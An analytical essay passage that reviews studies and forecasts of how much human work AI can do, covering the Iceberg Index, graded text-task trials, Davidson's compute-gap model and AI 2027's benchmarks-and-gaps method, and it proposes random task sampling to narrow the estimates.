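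Li and colleagues also show why some work may remain even when AI could do all of it. The cost of an AI system rises steeply as it approaches perfect accuracy. For example, if an inspector earns $50,000 a year, a system that does 70% of her work for $15,000 a year saves the firm $20,000. A more accurate system that does all of her work for $60,000 costs more than her salary, so the firm will buy the first system and keep paying someone for the other 30%.

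### What an overlap of skills shows

*The Iceberg Index* (Chopra, Bhattacharya and colleagues, 2025), a project by the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) and Oak Ridge National Laboratory, matched more than 32,000 skills used in 923 occupations to more than 13,000 AI tools. It counts a skill as automatable if there are tools that a language model can use for the relevant tasks. Weighted by wages, such skills make up 11.7% of the American labour market, or about $1.2 trillion a year. Computing and technology jobs account for only 2.2 percentage points of this, and the rest is mostly in administration, finance and professional services. Fortune (2025) cited the index in November when it reported that AI could already replace nearly 12% of the American workforce.

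In Project Iceberg's *The Iceberg Index*, a score of 12% for an occupation means that AI overlaps with skills worth 12% of its wages. The project's FAQ rejects reading the figure as a share of jobs. Suppose every bookkeeper spends a tenth of her paid time reading invoices, and a tool that does this goes on sale. The index for bookkeepers would rise by 10 percentage points even if the tool made too many mistakes to use alone, and no bookkeeper would necessarily lose her job. Fortune also wrote that the research covers work AI can do at a competitive or lower cost, but the FAQ lists economic incentives among the factors the index omits.

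The true share could be higher or lower than 11.7%. Chopra and colleagues call the figure an upper bound in one respect, because they assume that a skill AI has shown in one occupation carries over to others. They also call it conservative, because they count only commercial tools and not the abilities of the newest models. Their exclusion of robotics lowers the figure too. Nobody has measured whether these choices raise or lower it overall.

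The paper's two checks don't settle whether AI can do the work either, because neither involved giving an AI system a task and looking at the result. In the first, the paper's descriptions of skills correctly matched 85% of common career moves, which shows that they capture which jobs are similar. The second sorted states into three groups by exposure and again by use of Anthropic's Claude, and 69% landed in the same group both times. This check used the 2.2% index for technology jobs, not the 11.7% one.

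### Grading answers to thousands of text tasks

MIT FutureTech, a research group that studies the economics of computing, tested AI directly on far more kinds of work than any benchmark covers. *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues, 2026) started with 18,786 O\*NET tasks and used GPT-4 to pick out the 11,768 (62.6%) for which a language model might save at least 10% of the time. GPT-5 then wrote short, realistic examples of each task that included all the necessary information.

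The July 2026 version covers 6,648 tasks and 41 models released between June 2023 and August 2025. People with at least six months' experience in the occupation graded five answers to each example, without knowing that AI had written them. They scored each answer from 1 to 9 by how a manager would judge it. A 7 meant the manager could use the answer without edits, an 8 meant it was as good as an average worker's, and a 9 meant it was better. Across 60,845 grades, 60% of answers scored at least 7, about 50% scored at least 8, and 27% scored 9.

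The best models' success rate on tasks that take a person about an hour and a half rose steadily, from about 60% in the second quarter of 2024 to over 70% in the third quarter of 2025. Any score of 7 or more counted as a success. If the trend continues, Mertens and colleagues expect success rates on most of the tasks in their data to reach 88% to 97% by 2030, depending on how long the tasks take.

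They extend the trend in the odds of success, because a success rate that rose by a fixed number of points each year would eventually pass 100%. A simplified version of their calculation gives a similar result:

- At 60%, the odds are 60/40, or 1.5. At 70%, they are 70/30, or 2.33.
- The odds therefore rose by a factor of 1.56 in a year and a quarter, or about 1.42 a year.
- Four and a half years later, at the start of 2030, they would be 2.33 × 1.42⁴·⁵, or about 11.3.
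- Odds of 11.3 to 1 correspond to a success rate of about 92%.

If the odds grew half as fast on this scale, the success rate would be about 84%. Mertens and colleagues regard their projection as an upper limit because spending on computation may not keep growing as fast as it has recently. I am less sure that it is an upper limit, because Todd found that even AI experts had underestimated progress, and the newest model in the study is more than a year old.

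The projected success rate of 88% to 97% in 2030 leaves out the 37% of tasks that GPT-4 screened out at the start. If every task counted equally, it would amount to success on 55% to 61% of all O\*NET tasks, so the projection doesn't mean that only 3% to 12% of work will remain. Even 55% to 61% is too high, because most of the tasks in the study are only partly text. The models scored better on installation, maintenance and repair (69%) than on computing and mathematics (56%), because the study tested only the written part of repairers' work.

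The format also made the work easier than it would be in an office. The examples were about 150 words long, and the answers could be no longer than 700. The models didn't have to find missing information, open files, use professional software or deal with anyone over several days. This probably explains much of the difference from the Remote Labor Index, where the best agent completed 15.8% of freelance projects in July 2026.

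In *The Open Source Economic Index of AI Adoption and Capability*, Somerstep, Guha and colleagues (2026) tested an agent on O\*NET tasks that did require it to use software. They ran Kimi K2.5, a Chinese model, on almost 5,000 scenarios in nine occupations. Kimi usually followed the right general plan, averaging 4.08 out of 5 for completing the workflow, but it made only about 60% of the required tool calls correctly. If a task needs five calls and each has a 60% chance of being right, all five will be right only about 8% of the time. However, Kimi also wrote the scenarios and played the parts of the software and the user, so the results may reflect Kimi's idea of office work as much as the work itself.

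### Why 70% success may leave all the work

Mertens and colleagues found that length affected AI's success much less on these tasks than on METR's. AI's success rate was only about 6.6 percentage points lower on tasks ten times as long. They call this a "rising tide", because AI gets gradually better at everything. In a "crashing wave", AI would go from almost always failing to almost always succeeding at one group of tasks after another.

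The same average success rate can leave very different amounts of work. Suppose AI averages 70% across 100 tasks. If it always succeeds at 70 of them and always fails at the other 30, a firm can hand over the 70 once it knows which they are. If it succeeds 70% of the time at each task, the firm can't hand over any of them without someone checking the answers.

The results look more like the second case. At an 80% success rate, the best models never managed tasks that take a person more than about five minutes. For a firm that needs 95%, AI's 70% average would measure how often it helps, and the share of work it could do unsupervised might be close to zero. The rise to 88–97% would therefore matter more than the rise from 60% to 70%, since many tasks would pass 95% at about the same time.

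### A gap measured in computation

These studies start from what AI can do now. Davidson (2023), in *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds*, instead estimated how much harder the last tasks are to automate than the first. He asked how many times as much effective computation developers would need to train AI that can do all cognitive tasks as to train AI that can do 20% of them. He weighted tasks by their economic value in 2020 and included the mental part of physical jobs, such as what a plumber works out from looking at a pipe. He counted AI as able to do a task only if firms that made it a priority could profitably automate it within a year.

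His best guess was 10,000 times as much, or four tenfold steps, but he thought anything from about one to eight steps was plausible. The evidence he had was indirect:

- GPT-3 used about 300 times as much training computation as GPT-2. Davidson guessed that it might take two more jumps of that size to get from 20% to 100%. 300 × 300 is 90,000, or about five steps.
- Among people, a brain 10% larger goes with about five more IQ points. Extended very boldly, a brain ten times as large would add about 120 points, which suggests a gap of only one or two steps.
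- Some tasks may require AI to learn from examples that each last a month instead of ten seconds. A month is about 260,000 times as long, so the gap could be more than five steps.

The brain comparison is the weakest of these, because it treats ability as a single scale. AI can be much better than people at some tasks and much worse at others, as Davidson points out, so it might do 20% of work long before it can do the rest.

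The size of the gap greatly affects how much work remains. The table uses the illustrative assumption that each tenfold step between 20% and 100% covers an equal share of the tasks.

| Tenfold steps after AI can do 20% | Left if the gap is 2 steps | Left if it is 4 | Left if it is 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| 1 | 40% | 60% | 70% |
| 2 | 0% | 40% | 60% |
| 4 | 0% | 0% | 40% |

To turn steps into years, Davidson estimated how fast effective computation would grow. At half a step a year, four steps would take eight years. He then allowed for AI speeding up its own development and for uncertainty about the inputs, which reduced his median to three years. He gave a 10% chance that it would take less than about four months and a 10% chance that it would take more than 20 years.

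This range conveys our ignorance better than a single percentage, but Davidson assumes that some amount of computation would be enough for every cognitive task, so his method can't detect a large set of tasks that AI never manages to do. It is also hard to tell when AI has reached 20%. In 2023 he reasoned that automating 1% of cognitive work would add about $500 billion a year to world output, so AI, with sales of at most $100 billion, could not have reached even 1%. By July 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic alone were earning at a combined annual rate of $100 billion, which by the same reasoning corresponds to 0.2% of cognitive work. But sales may understate what AI can do, because firms may take years to buy what they could already use.

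### Benchmarks and gaps

The forecasters behind the AI 2027 scenario made an allowance for the difference between tests and real work. In AI 2027's *Timelines Forecast*, they tried to predict when a leading company would have a "superhuman coder", an AI that can do any coding task its best engineer can, but much faster and more cheaply. Their "benchmarks-and-gaps" method starts with the date when AI will saturate RE-Bench, a benchmark of AI research tasks. It then adds the time needed to get from that system to one that can handle real projects. With an allowance for the unforeseen, a forecast of this kind has three parts:

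date of saturation + time to close the known gaps + time to close gaps nobody has thought of

A forecaster might predict that AI will saturate a benchmark in January 2027 and that the known gaps, such as longer projects and lower costs, will take two more years to close. If earlier forecasters' lists of gaps typically covered half of the eventual delay, unforeseen gaps would add another two years, moving the date to January 2031. If the lists covered 90%, unforeseen gaps would add less than three months. The delay from unforeseen gaps can therefore be as long as the delay from known ones, but it is the part of the estimate with the least evidence.

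Critics of the method say people are bad at guessing what a task requires, so new gaps keep appearing once AI has closed the old ones. The history of driverless cars supports this objection. Someone who watched cars complete a mock city course in 2007 could have listed pedestrians and bad weather as remaining problems, but probably not a line of patrol cars holding back traffic. But newer benchmarks resemble real work much more closely than chess did, so there may be fewer surprises left.

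A later update to AI 2027 lengthened one forecaster's timelines noticeably but not greatly, and left a substantial chance of a superhuman coder by 2027. The forecasters also accepted a criticism that their date for saturating RE-Bench didn't fit the trend in time horizons, and agreed that the benchmark perhaps didn't belong in the model. If the model's starting point, the saturation of RE-Bench, is in doubt, an allowance for later gaps won't capture all the uncertainty.

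The method also produces a date for one kind of work, not a share of all work. Estimating that share would require listing the gaps for hundreds of occupations, most of which have no benchmark to start from.

### How far the evidence limits the answer

If we subtract each of these figures from 100%, we get wildly different amounts of remaining work:

| Source | What AI can do, or will | What that would leave |
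|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu | 4.6% of tasks, within ten years | 95.4% |
| Chopra and colleagues | Skills worth 11.7% of wages, in 2025 | 88.3% |
| Eloundou and colleagues | Halve the time for 47–56% of tasks, with 2023 models and extra software | 44–53% |
| Mertens and colleagues | Succeed at 88–97% of attempts at text tasks, by 2030 | 3–12% |

The last column is misleading in every row because none of these studies measured AI's success on all work. It is more honest to separate what testers have measured from what they haven't. The following example is the author's own illustration, although its 10% figure is close to Mercor's estimate of the share of working hours that benchmarks cover.

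Suppose tests cover 10% of working hours and AI succeeds on 70% of those. Let *u* be the unknown share of the other hours that AI could do. Then:

share AI can do = (10% × 70%) + (90% × *u*)

The total ranges from 7% if AI can do none of the untested work (*u* = 0) to 97% if it can do all of it (*u* = 1), so the share that remains could be anywhere from 3% to 93%.

Better scores on the same tests would not narrow the estimate. If AI's success rate on the tested tenth of work hours rose from 70% to 100%, the range for the share of all work it can do would move from 7–97% to 10–100%, which is just as wide. If tests covered half of all hours and AI still succeeded on 70% of the tested work, the range would shrink to 35–85%.

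Narrowing the range now requires assumptions. The table uses Korinek and colleagues' estimate that about 62% of American employment is in cognitive occupations, and treats this as a share of hours. Assuming that all the tested work is in those occupations, 52% of hours are untested cognitive work.

| Assumption | Lowest share AI can do | Highest |
|---|---|---|
| None | 7% | 97% |
| AI does no better on untested work than on tested work | 7% | 70% |
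| AI can do none of the work in other occupations | 7% | 59% |
| Both of these | 7% | 43% |
| Both, and AI does at least half as well on untested cognitive work as on tested work | 25% | 43% |

Each step towards the final range could be wrong, though the range looks useful. AI may do better on some untested work than on tested work. For example, testers seem to have ignored legal secretaries because the market for their work is small, not because the work is hard. Counting every hour of a plumber's job as work AI can't do is also too strict, because plumbers spend some of those hours writing quotes and ordering parts.

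The assumption that raises the minimum from 7% to 25% is the most doubtful. When Mercor wrote new tasks in the style of GDPval, models kept most of their scores. But on longer professional tasks that an agent can also do by typing commands, GPT-5.5 scored less than a third of what it scored on Terminal-Bench. If untested office work differs from the benchmarks as much as those two tests differ from each other, the minimum would be about 17%.

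### What a random sample would add

Testers could replace most of these assumptions by trying AI on a random draw of untested tasks, with each task's chance of selection in proportion to the hours people spend on it. For a sample of *n* tasks with a success rate of *p*, the 95% margin of error is roughly:

1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*)

If AI succeeded at 60 of 200 tasks, *p* would be 30%, with a margin of 6.4 percentage points. Adding the work that benchmarks already cover gives 7% + (90% × 30%) = 34%, with a margin of 5.7 points. So 200 tests would narrow the range from 7–97% to about 28–40%, without any assumption about how untested work compares with tested work.

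Estimating the share of work that remains requires a random sample of tasks, not just a large one. Mertens and colleagues tested more than 6,000 tasks, but their results don't cover the ones they screened out. Graders also chose tasks from a list for their occupation, so they may have favoured familiar or simple ones.

Some of the sampled tasks would be very hard to test. Suppose the testers found no fair way to score 40 of the 200 tasks, such as settling a dispute between colleagues or planning a child's summer, and AI succeeded at 60 of the other 160. Its success rate on the full sample would be 30% if it would have failed at all 40, and 50% if it would have succeeded at all of them. The estimate for all work would then range from 34% to 52%, before allowing for sampling error. Leaving out the 40 tasks would make the result look more precise but bring back the bias that the random draw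 had removed.

Testers should also have the AI attempt each task several times. An AI with a 70% chance of success on every attempt will pass about 70% of tasks when tested once, but fewer than 1% if passing requires at least 19 successes in 20 attempts. Publishing both figures would show how much of the work AI can help with and how much a firm could hand over to it.

Even if testers drew a new sample every year, they would learn little about the last stage of automation. If tasks that AI could never do made up 1% of working hours, a sample of 200 would contain about two of them, and the testers could not tell them from tasks that AI would learn to do the following year.
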